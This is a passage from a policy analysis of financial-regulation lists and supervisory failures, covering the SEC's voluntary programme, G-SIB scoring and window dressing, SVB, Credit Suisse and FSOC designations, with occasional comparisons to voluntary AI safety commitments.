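| Merrill Lynch | Agreed in September to a sale to Bank of America | Federal Reserve, as part of Bank of America |
| Goldman Sachs | Became a bank holding company in September | Federal Reserve |
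| Morgan Stanley | Became a bank holding company in September | Federal Reserve |

The programme had no banks left to supervise. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme. The Federal Reserve did not depend on the banks' consent in the same way, and unlike the SEC, it could lend to a firm in distress.

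### Passing the tests and failing anyway

According to its own data, Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity standards the whole time, including in the week it collapsed. Its capital ratio never fell below 10 percent. It had to hold $5 billion in liquid assets, half of what each of the other four banks had to hold, and it had $21 billion in early March 2008.

The liquidity standard required a bank to plan for a year without unsecured loans, but let it assume that it could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns lost that kind of borrowing within days. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the bank had been more cautious than the standard required. More than a year before the collapse, it had developed a 60-day analysis that did not assume secured loans would always be available, and it had started asking lenders to commit to loans in advance.

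Investors also had doubts about Bear Stearns that its capital ratio did not reflect. One ten-year bond that the bank had recently issued paid 3.62 percentage points more than government debt, and by March 2008 the gap had widened to 4.60 points. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, found no evidence that SEC officials had pressed the bank to raise more capital before that month.

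An AI company could likewise comply with its own safety framework and still release a dangerous model.

### Warnings that nobody followed up

Before Bear Stearns joined the program, SEC staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities were growing and had exceeded the bank's internal limits. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the staff made no effort to limit these holdings. They also knew that the bank's risk managers at times lacked expertise in these securities, that the risk team was understaffed, and that it worked so close to the traders that its independence was in doubt.

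When the bank applied in 2005, it gave the SEC proposed stress scenarios, most of them about the market for home loans. Kyle found no documents showing that the bank had used these scenarios, or discussed them with the SEC again, until 2007. Even then, the SEC's records contained no discussion of a complete breakdown of the mortgage market combined with falling house prices.

The programme had about 25 staff for the five banks. Teams of three monitored each bank, mainly through meetings and informal discussions. The inspection office had seven people and no head. The SEC approved four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them.

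In March 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspections from one part of the SEC to another. Eighteen months later, the new office had not completed any inspections. Problems the old office had found also got lost in the move, because each office thought the other was responsible for following them up. When the auditors asked what had become of 20 known issues at the banks, staff had to do detailed research in some cases, because they had no formal system for tracking issues.

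The SEC's rule required outside auditors to report on each bank's risk controls, but officials let the banks' own internal auditors do it. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the officials had no explicit authority to do so. The White House accord of September 2026 gives external auditors a similar task, and such a requirement can be weakened unnoticed if nobody outside the companies checks who does the work.

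Investors did not get a timely warning either. A different SEC division took about seven and a half months to send Bear Stearns questions about its annual report, including some about its exposure to subprime mortgages. The bank answered at the end of January 2008, more than three months late. The division finished reviewing the answer on 2 April, after the bank had collapsed.

### The SEC's reply

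SEC managers accepted 21 of the auditors' 26 recommendations, and Cox said all 26 deserved support. The division that ran the programme accepted most of those addressed to it but called the report "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff and had relied on informal notes. The auditors replied that they had consulted the division throughout five months of work, and that it had not answered two sets of their questions.

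The division's best argument was that commercial banks around the world used the same capital standards, and that hardly anyone had foreseen a market in which banks could not borrow against good collateral. The division had added a liquidity requirement that went beyond the international rules. It also said its job was to check whether Bear Stearns measured and controlled its risks, not to choose the bank's business strategy.

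This is a fair defence of the standards, and Bear Stearns might well have failed even if a more diligent supervisor had applied them. The auditors did not claim otherwise, since they had not tried to determine why the bank collapsed. But the argument does not excuse approving banks before inspecting them, or going 18 months without completing an inspection.

### Whether the 2004 rule raised leverage

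According to a common account of the financial crisis, the SEC abolished a limit on the banks' borrowing in 2004. ProPublica's *SEC Oversight of Investment Banks Was in Shambles* describes a short meeting on 28 April that year at which the commissioners considered the banks' request for an exemption. It reports that the banks' debt rose sharply afterwards, and that many people, including a former SEC official, saw the decision as one of the causes of the crisis.

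The old rule let a brokerage either keep its debts below 15 times its net capital or keep net capital equal to at least 2 percent of certain sums, mainly what its customers owed it. The SEC's staff replied that the five banks' brokerages already used the second option. If so, the 15-to-1 limit did not apply to them and the programme could not have removed it.

Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth* (2012) points out that investment banks' leverage was as high in 1997 and 1998 as it was just before the crisis.

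The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) accepts that the rule left the permitted leverage ratio unchanged, but argues that it changed how brokerages calculated their net capital. The law professor John Coffee argued to the Senate Banking Committee in March 2009 that the SEC had in effect let the banks decide how much capital they needed. He overstated this a little, since the SEC set a confidence level and a multiplier, but the banks built the models.

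The popular version is therefore wrong about the limit. Bear Stearns' ratio of 33 to 1 was also for the whole group, which the net capital rule had never covered. The new rule may still have had some effect, because smaller deductions let a brokerage do the same business with less capital. The banks' high leverage in the 1990s shows only that they could borrow that much without the new rule. A stronger criticism of the SEC is that in 2004 it gained oversight of the parent companies but set no limit on their leverage, although banking regulators had one for commercial banks.

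### How much voluntary membership mattered

Cox blamed the programme's failure on its voluntary nature. This explanation suited the SEC because it put much of the responsibility on Congress. But his staff told the auditors that they had always believed they had broad authority to make a bank raise capital or reduce its risks. If they were right, the SEC had this power over Bear Stearns and did not use it.

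The staff also said that a bank's ability to leave caused tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose stricter requirements. This is plausible even though leaving would have been expensive, because a supervisor may avoid a confrontation that could drive a member out. But the banks' freedom to leave cannot explain why the SEC failed to track its own findings.

The SEC Office of Inspector General published a second audit the same day, covering a compulsory programme that required 146 brokerages to file information about the risks of their wider groups. Nearly a third had not done so, and staff reviewed only six firms' filings in depth. Making the investment banks' programme compulsory would have stopped the banks from leaving, but it would have achieved little if the SEC had enforced it in the same way.

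The programme covered the five largest independent investment banks in the United States, including the three that collapsed or had to sell themselves. A longer list of firms would not have saved Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers. Their failures are evidence against relying on firms' consent and a small, passive supervisor, even when the programme covers the right firms.

The programme left out other firms that took large risks. The insurer AIG, which regulators designated as systemically important only in 2013, had a derivatives unit that sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. The government had to rescue AIG the day after Lehman announced its bankruptcy. The programme also left out the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the government took control of both in September 2008.

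The auditors recommended that the SEC study whether to supervise more large groups as a whole. Leaving AIG out of the programme was a gap, because its losses threatened the banks that had bought credit protection from it. Including AIG would have given the SEC a right to information about those contracts, but the SEC already had a good deal of information about Bear Stearns' mortgages and did not act on it.

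## The list of global systemically important banks and the failures outside it

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators drew up a list of very large banks, which banks cannot decline to join. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) named the first global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), and it revises the list every year. A listed bank must get a larger share of its funding from shareholders than other banks do, so that it can absorb larger losses before it fails. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the two surviving firms from the SEC's voluntary programme, are on the list today, as are JP Morgan and Bank of America, which bought two of the other firms in that programme.

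The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, wrote the method for choosing global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Its decisions have no legal force, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), so national authorities have to apply them through their own laws. The method needed the agreement of governments but not of the banks. American regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, treat any bank holding company with a high enough score as a G-SIB. In France, the national supervisor notifies the bank of its G-SIB status, as Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports.

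### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

*Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook, sets out a method for scoring banks in five categories, each weighted at 20 percent.

| Category | What the bank reports | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly take over a very large bank's business |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside its home country | Authorities in many countries have to coordinate if it fails |
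| Interconnectedness | What it lends to and owes other financial firms, and the securities it has issued | Its losses can spread to those firms |
| Substitutability | Assets it looks after for clients, payments, underwriting and trading volume | Clients may struggle to find another provider |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | A complicated bank takes longer to wind up |

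Officials score a bank on each indicator by dividing the bank's amount by the total for a worldwide sample of banks and multiplying by 10,000. This gives the bank's share in *basis points*, or hundredths of one percent, so a bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. Officials then average the indicators within each category. In the substitutability category, underwriting and trading volume each get half the weight of each of the other two indicators. Officials then average the five category scores and round the result to a whole number.

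The committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found in 2013 that this category had a larger effect than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets.

The sample includes the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. These banks must all supply the data.

A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. The committee sorts the G-SIBs into *buckets*, each 100 points wide. The lowest bucket, from 130 to 229, carries a capital surcharge of 1 percent, and the next four carry 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5 percent. These are percentages of *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more. According to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), regulators try to keep the top bucket empty because the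 threat of the highest surcharge should discourage the largest banks from growing further.

Supervisors can override the scores, for example by adding a bank that scores below 130. The committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases and to support their judgement with verifiable evidence. A supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower surcharge for a bank from its own country than to seek a higher one. This is sensible because a national supervisor might want to protect its own country's banks.

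The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail, so a bank of modest size scores low even if it is reckless. Supervisors have to follow the same principle when they use their judgement, which means they cannot add a small bank to the list just because it takes too many risks.

### One bank on either side of the cutoff

An invented bank with €1,460 billion of exposures shows how the calculation works. The sample for the 2025 list had total exposures of €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a page of data on the scores. The bank's score for size is therefore:

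1,460 ÷ 112,282 × 10,000 ≈ 130

The complexity score is based on the hypothetical bank's derivatives with a face value of €9,000 billion, €10 billion of assets that are hard to value, and €60 billion of securities for trading or sale. Its shares of the sample totals give scores of 126, 132 and 135, which average 131. Its assumed scores in the other categories are 150 for cross-border activity, 130 for interconnectedness and 114 for substitutability.

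In December the bank and its trading partners cancel contracts that roughly offset one another. This reduces the face value of the bank's derivatives by a fifth, to €7,200 billion, and lowers its complexity score to 123.

| Category | Before the cancellations | After the cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 130 | 130 |
| Cross-border activity | 150 | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | 130 | 130 |
| Substitutability | 114 | 114 |
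| Complexity | 131 | 123 |
| Overall score | 131 | 129 |

A bank with a score of 131 is a G-SIB, and if it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra €5 billion of capital. If it cancels contracts and its score falls to 129, it no longer needs the extra capital unless supervisors use their judgement to add it to the list. But its failure would do nearly as much damage as before, because the cancelled contracts largely offset one another.

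The scores are shares of a total, so a bank's score also depends on what other banks do. If several large rivals shrink, a bank's score rises even if its own business stays the same.

### The list of November 2026

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, which Portfolio gives by bucket:

| Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | None |
| 2.5% | JP Morgan Chase |
| 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
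| 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Goldman Sachs, Groupe Crédit Agricole, UBS |
| 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Groupe BPCE, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed buckets, with BNP Paribas moving up and the Japanese bank MUFG moving down. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the same 29 banks have been on the list since 2023, when the FSB added Bank of Communications and removed Credit Suisse and UniCredit.

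Five of the 29 banks on the list are Chinese. They did not need an invitation, because the committee applies the same formula to them as to every other bank. Only three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, and none signed the White House texts. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the banking method, because Chinese authorities belong to the bodies that run it and none helped to write the Seoul text.

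The method is slow. The new list uses data from the end of 2025, and BNP Paribas does not have to meet its higher surcharge until January 2028. A bank that moves down can normally use its lower surcharge at once, but its national authority may delay this.

The capital banks must hold can also differ from the percentages in the table. The Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American G-SIBs, and in March 2026 it proposed recalibrating them. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) estimates that this and other changes would together reduce the capital the largest American banking groups need by about 4.8 percent, or $42.1 billion. A government can thus lower the capital requirements for listed banks without removing any of them from the list.

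### Banks that shrink for the year-end count

Until the recent reforms, most indicators measured a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank could lower its score by shrinking for a few days and growing back in January, a practice known as *window dressing*.

Repurchase agreements, or *repos*, are well suited to this because they count towards several of the indicators, and a bank can cut them within days and rebuild them just as quickly. In a repo, a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day, so in effect it borrows money overnight. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2023) examined supervisory data on 22 large banks from December 2014 to June 2023 and found that their repo volumes fell sharply at year-end.

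Banks may shrink in December for reasons other than managing their scores. Some taxes and levies also depend on year-end balance sheets, and clients may trade less over the holidays. To show that score management plays a part, researchers have to show that banks with more to gain from a lower score shrink more than others.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that systemically important banks in Europe reduced a range of activities at year-end. The effect was stronger for banks that had more to gain and for those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, a pattern that holidays alone would not produce. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), who also studied banks in the European Union, concluded in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* that year-end reductions could be large enough to lower a bank's surcharge or keep it off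 the list.

Basel Committee researchers compared how banks' behaviour changed after the G-SIB rules arrived. They attributed about half of some year-end contractions to window dressing by G-SIBs, with especially large adjustments in derivatives, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. If that is right, about half had some other cause, so the total December fall is a poor measure of how much banks manipulate their scores.

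Window dressing also harms other banks and clients. The Basel Committee pointed out that it raises the scores of banks that do not do it, because the scores are relative. A bank that keeps lending normally in December could face a higher surcharge because its rivals cut back. Clients who need short-term funding at year-end may also find that several large banks have withdrawn from the market at once.

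In March 2024 the Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" and proposed using averages over the whole year (*Global systemically important banks*, 2024). It considered daily, month-end and quarter-end figures and saw benefits in daily ones, according to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2024).

The choice of average can change the invented bank's score. If the bank keeps derivatives of €9,000 billion for 360 days and €7,200 billion for the last five, its daily average is about €8,975 billion and its score remains 131. An average of four quarter-end figures would also leave the score at 131 if the bank shrank only in December. But if it shrank for a few days at the end of every quarter, the quarter-end average would be €7,200 billion and the score would be 129 again. To get that score with daily figures, the bank would have to stay small for most of the year, which would mean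 actually doing less business.

Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal was not based on robust evidence of window dressing. Their members would bear the cost of daily reporting, and some would lose a way to reduce their surcharges. The objection is somewhat persuasive against studies that only document a fall in December, but much less so against those that compare banks with different incentives. The committee still published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, along with a consultation on the wider method (Basel Committee (2026)).

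### Where the lending went

A surcharge makes lending more expensive for a listed bank than for an unlisted one. Listed banks may then lend less, and their customers may borrow from unlisted banks instead. If those banks have weaker safeguards, part of the risk moves outside the list.

In *GSIB surcharges and bank lending*, Favara, Ivanov and Rezende (2021) used American data on individual corporate loans to compare what different banks lent to the same company. If a company borrows less from a bank with a high surcharge but not from its other banks, its own need for money is unlikely to be the reason. They found that the surcharges reduced lending by G-SIBs, but the affected companies borrowed more from other banks, so their total borrowing and investment did not fall.

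This is good for the companies, but its effect on financial stability is harder to judge. Regulators wanted the largest banks to become less dominant, and a loan that moves from JP Morgan to a smaller lender contributes to that. The smaller lender may also know the borrower well and hold plenty of capital. But it has lighter obligations, and if many such lenders take on similar loans, they could get into trouble together even though none is large enough for the list.

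Behn and Schramm (2020), in *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, instead found no effect on the overall supply of credit, but G-SIBs began lending to safer borrowers and on less risky terms. They compared G-SIBs with other banks before and after the reforms, using data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, usually to large companies. Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang (2023), in *GSIB status and corporate lending*, also used syndicated loans but found that designated banks cut their lending.

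The results of the American study and of Behn and Schramm's conflict less than they seem to. Favara and colleagues measured how the surcharges themselves affected lending by American banks, whereas Behn and Schramm looked at the whole package of reforms for G-SIBs in many countries. A bank might also reduce ordinary company loans while keeping its place in large syndicates, which bring it other business. This cannot explain why Behn and Schramm's results differ from those of Degryse and colleagues, who also studied syndicated loans. Those results may differ because of the periods, banks and borrowers they compared.

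None of the three studies shows that the list caused an unlisted bank to fail. But their findings make it unsafe to assume that a surcharge that removes risk from a listed bank also removes it from the system. Risk may also move to non-banks, such as insurers and investment funds, which can take over business from banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank: small by the formula

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had about $210 billion in assets at the end of 2022, after roughly tripling in size in two years. It held much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

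On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the day after that. Regulators closed it on 10 March. Two days later the American authorities declared that its failure posed a systemic risk, which allowed them to protect its uninsured deposits. They did the same for Signature Bank, which was about half as large.

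Silicon Valley Bank had never been on the G-SIB list or in the Basel Committee's published samples. It had assets of about €200 billion, and the sample's total exposures at the end of 2022 were €102,639 billion, so its size score would have been about 19. Size is a fifth of the overall score, so it would have added about 4 points towards the 130 needed. Even with the same share of every other indicator, the bank would have had to be almost seven times as large to reach 130, so neither a closer reading of the cutoff nor a slightly lower one would have put it on the list.

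Supervisors could in theory have used their judgement to add a regional lender with few foreign operations to the list. But they would have needed verifiable evidence that its failure could damage the world economy, and the best evidence came only when it failed.

The formula measures direct damage, such as losses for other financial firms or interruptions to payments. The danger in March 2023 was that depositors at other banks would see the same weaknesses in their own banks. Many banks held bonds that had lost value, and some also relied on large uninsured deposits. A run on one could start runs on others even if the banks had never done business together.

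### The threshold and the supervisors

A threshold in American law was more relevant. The law Congress passed after the 2008 crisis imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised that figure to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories, and Silicon Valley Bank later entered the one with the lightest requirements.

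Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the failure, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published in April 2023. The review found that the bank's managers and directors had failed to control its risks. It also found that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew, and that when they did find problems, they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. It also concluded that the changes of 2018 and 2019, along with a less assertive attitude at the Fed, had lowered standards and made supervision less effective.

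Under the earlier, stricter rules, the bank would have had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. The review estimates that it would have been about 9 percent short of that amount in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. The lighter rules in force also did not require the bank to take the Fed's own stress test until 2024, and they let it leave unrealised losses on some of its bonds out of its capital ratio.

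The stricter liquidity rule would not have enabled the bank to survive the run, because it assumes much slower withdrawals than those of March 2023, when customers took out or tried to take out most of their deposits within two days. But if the bank had reported a shortfall under the rule in December, it would have had to act while it still had time, and it might have shortened the maturity of its bonds or raised capital before its customers panicked.

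Supervisors failed separately from the rules, because they already had authority to act under the lighter ones. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors knew about its problems managing liquidity and interest rates. In 2022 they began drafting an agreement to make the bank correct its liquidity problems, but they had not delivered it by March 2023.

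Firmer supervision looks more likely than stricter rules to have prevented the bank's failure. Under the stricter rules, the bank would have reported worse figures, but the same slow supervisors might have reacted to them as slowly as they did to their own findings. Firmer supervisors would have pressed the bank in 2022 over weaknesses that its examiners had already identified, even under the lighter rules. The higher threshold still contributed to the failure, because it delayed closer supervision and gave officials fewer clear breaches to act on.

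The Fed was reviewing its own conduct, so its criticism of its supervisors is persuasive. Its criticism of the 2019 changes should be treated with more caution, because they were made before Barr took office and he already favoured stricter capital rules. The estimates of the liquidity shortfall are more useful than his general view, because others can check them against the bank's accounts and the old rule.

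### Credit Suisse: on the list and rescued the same month

Credit Suisse had been on the list since 2011. In the November 2022 edition, four months before its collapse, it was in the lowest bucket, with a 1 percent capital surcharge. It had gone through years of losses and scandals, and customers withdrew well over 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022.

Credit Suisse's share price fell sharply on 15 March 2023 after its largest shareholder ruled out providing more capital. That evening the Swiss central bank and the financial supervisor FINMA said the bank met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Its main capital ratio had been about 14 percent at the end of 2022. On 19 March the Swiss government announced that UBS, a larger Swiss rival, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs.

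The government offered to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the central bank provided very large emergency loans. FINMA wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds that Credit Suisse had issued to absorb losses in a crisis. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it, so taxpayers did not pay for the takeover, though they carried the risk for several months.

Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and still lost its customers' confidence, as Bear Stearns had in 2008. The G-SIB method measures how much damage a bank's failure would do compared with the failure of other very large banks, and it is not designed to detect this kind of weakness. Credit Suisse's place in the lowest bucket was therefore not a mistake, but a supervisor would have been wrong to take it as a sign of safety.

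Being on the list had some benefits. Credit Suisse had to hold extra capital and bonds that could absorb losses, and the authorities had planned for its failure. This preparation gave them more options but did not commit them to one. They wrote off some of the bonds and chose a takeover instead of the main plan, which would have forced losses on many more creditors.

A bank can endanger the financial system without coming near the criteria for the G-SIB list, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Listing it would have required it to hold more capital, but would not have made its supervisors act on their findings. Credit Suisse needed a rescue even though it had been on the list for more than a decade, so a longer list would not have helped it.

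The rescue also took one bank off the list and made UBS larger. UBS is now in the bucket with a 1.5 percent surcharge. If UBS fails, there is no Swiss bank of similar size to buy it.

### Features that the AI lists lack

Anyone can find out why a bank is on the G-SIB list. The Basel Committee publishes the cutoff, the totals and each bank's figures, so outsiders can estimate a score even for a bank that was never in the sample. Nobody can do this for the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, because neither has criteria for inclusion. The American testing programme of 2026 has a threshold, but officials keep it secret.

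Secrecy has one advantage, because a bank can aim for a score of 129 only if it knows that the cutoff is 130. An AI developer could likewise keep a training run just below a published compute threshold. The committee's remedy of measuring over the whole year has no obvious counterpart for a model that a company trains once. Regulators could instead use several criteria, as the committee does, so that a developer that avoided one might still meet another.

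Annual revision would have helped the Seoul list most. Bank of Communications joined the G-SIB list in 2023 because its importance had grown. DeepSeek's importance also grew, but the Seoul hosts had no procedure requiring them to reconsider it. But a year may be too long for AI, given how often the leading Chinese developer changes. If a duty took effect two years after the date of the data behind it, as it does for banks, developers would have replaced most models before it applied to them.

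Banks in the sample must also supply data whether or not they end up on the list, so officials can notice a bank approaching the cutoff. The wider disclosure rule covers banks with more than €200 billion of exposures, even those outside the sample, and Silicon Valley Bank was close to that size when it failed. Walker (2026) writes in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the threshold to €350 billion would reduce this additional group by 60 percent. That would save many banks some work but give the public less information about banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size.

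For AI, the closest equivalent is the European AI Act's requirement that developers notify the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold. The voluntary lists have no similar requirement, so their hosts learn about a company outside the list from the press, its own publications or tests of models it has already released.

The most important difference is that banks outside the list are still regulated. They must hold a licence, meet minimum capital requirements and let supervisors examine them. National authorities can also place them on a domestic list with its own surcharge. India's new rules, for example, require domestically important banks to hold capital equal to 4 percent of their total exposures and other banks 3.5 percent, according to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*. Staying off the Indian list therefore lowers a bank's requirement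 by only half a percentage point.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could find its problems because basic banking rules covered it, and the authorities could close it and protect its depositors within a weekend. An AI developer not named in a voluntary safety commitment has no comparable minimum duties unless a separate law imposes them.

The rules for unlisted banks can still be too weak, and governments keep changing them. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed stricter capital calculations for every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. Their March 2026 proposal would generally leave banks below $700 billion under simpler rules, except those with large foreign or trading businesses, as Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains. The 2023 plan would have covered a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank, but the 2026 plan would cover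 it only if it had a large foreign or trading business.

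## The American list of systemically important non-banks, which emptied

The G-SIB list has included about 30 banks since 2011. A comparable American list for other financial firms never had more than four names, and it has had none since October 2018. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate a non-bank, such as an insurer or a finance company. A designated firm comes under Federal Reserve supervision whether or not it agrees. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, which consists mainly of the heads of the federal financial regulators.

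### How the Council names a firm

A court opinion on one of the four designations, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), sets out the legal test. A firm is eligible if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities or at least 85 percent of its assets relate to them. The Council can then designate it if "material financial distress" at the firm, or the size, nature or mix of its activities, could threaten the financial stability of the United States.

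Congress listed ten factors that the Council must consider, including the firm's leverage, its dealings with other large financial firms, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. Another is how far the firm manages assets for others instead of owning them, so Congress evidently had fund managers in mind as well as insurers.

Under the procedure the Council adopted in 2012, a designation went through these steps:

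1. Staff applied numerical thresholds for size, debt and similar measures to a broad group of non-banks.
2. They studied the firms that stood out, using public information and data from other regulators. The firms did not know about this.
3. The Council told a firm that it was under review and invited it to submit evidence.
4. The Council voted on a proposed designation, and the firm could ask for a hearing.
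5. The Council took a final vote, which needed a two-thirds majority that included the Treasury Secretary.

The thresholds only selected candidates. Unlike the Basel Committee's score, they did not produce a result that outsiders could calculate for themselves.

After a designation, the Federal Reserve must set requirements for the firm's capital, liquidity and risk management, among other things. The firm can ask a federal court to rescind the designation, but only on the ground that it was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard under which judges normally defer to the agency. The Council must review every designation once a year.

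### Four firms and how they left

| Firm | Designated | Left the list | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council released it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It sold most of its business, and the Council released it |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council released it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court rescinded the designation |

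By the summer of 2016 only the insurers AIG and Prudential were left on the list, as the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, noted. AIG had roughly halved in size since its rescue in 2008, though mostly before the Council named it. Prudential had changed much less. The Council released both after the change of administration in 2017, when new officials were taking over its member agencies. Prudential's exit in particular suggests that a list based on judgement can change with the people who make the judgement.

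### GE Capital: shrinking until the label no longer fitted

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric. One of the Council's main concerns in 2013 was GE Capital's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, according to A&O Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital* (2016). A firm borrows this money from other institutions and has to renew it often, so it can disappear quickly in a crisis.

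Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds Systemically Important Designation of GE Capital* reports that GE Capital sold about $272 billion of assets after its designation. The company applied for release on 31 March 2016. Its chief executive, Keith Sherin, said in American Banker's *GE Capital Asks Regulators to Rescind SIFI Label* that the plan to change its business model, shrink and reduce its risks had succeeded. No designated firm had tried to win release this way before. The Council's staff met the company in April and May, and the Council voted unanimously to release it in late June.

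The advocacy group Better Markets cited this as proof that the law was working in *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016). The result fits the purpose of designation, because a firm whose failure had worried regulators became much less dangerous. But some General Electric investors also wanted the company to concentrate on industry, so it might have sold much of GE Capital anyway.

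GE Capital sold some of its loans to Wells Fargo, which is on the G-SIB list, and others to the investment firm Blackstone, which the Council has never designated. Splitting a large portfolio among several owners can reduce the damage from any one failure, but it can also move part of the risk to firms with lighter supervision, as some of the research on bank surcharges suggests.

### MetLife: what the court decided

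In July 2013 the Council told MetLife, one of the largest American life insurers, that it was under review. Over the next 14 months Council staff met the company 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. In December 2014 the Council designated MetLife by nine votes to one because it judged that the company's distress could threaten the financial system, and MetLife sued.

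Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected MetLife's first argument, that it was ineligible for designation because too much of its insurance business was abroad. But she rescinded the designation because of how the Council had treated three questions: how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, how much damage that would do, and what designation would cost the company.

In its 2012 guidance, the Council sorted the statutory factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability to estimate the damage from a firm's distress, and leverage, funding risks and existing supervision to judge how vulnerable the firm was to distress. When it designated MetLife, the Council used all six categories to assess the damage and assumed MetLife was in distress without assessing how likely that was.

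Collyer held that the Council had committed itself to assessing vulnerability and could not stop doing so without acknowledging the change and giving good reasons. The Council had insisted, even at the hearing, that its position had not changed. Because Collyer did not hold that Dodd-Frank itself requires an estimate of likelihood, the Council could have solved this problem for later cases by openly rewriting its guidance.

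The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". The Council added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife but did not estimate how much they would lose. For example, it noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of security connected with the company and "could sustain losses". If those investors eventually recovered 90 percent of their money, they would lose about $3 billion, not the full $30.6 billion.

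MetLife also wanted the Council to deduct $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that creditors could seize if the company did not pay. The Council answered that creditors would push down market prices by selling the collateral, which could hurt other firms. This concern was reasonable, since forced sales did a lot of damage in 2008, but the Council had not estimated the effect of those sales either.

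The Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, because Dodd-Frank does not list cost among the factors. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency had to consider cost when deciding whether regulation was "appropriate and necessary". Dodd-Frank tells the Council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. She reasoned that cost could be such a factor, because billions of dollars in new expenses might make MetLife more likely to fail.

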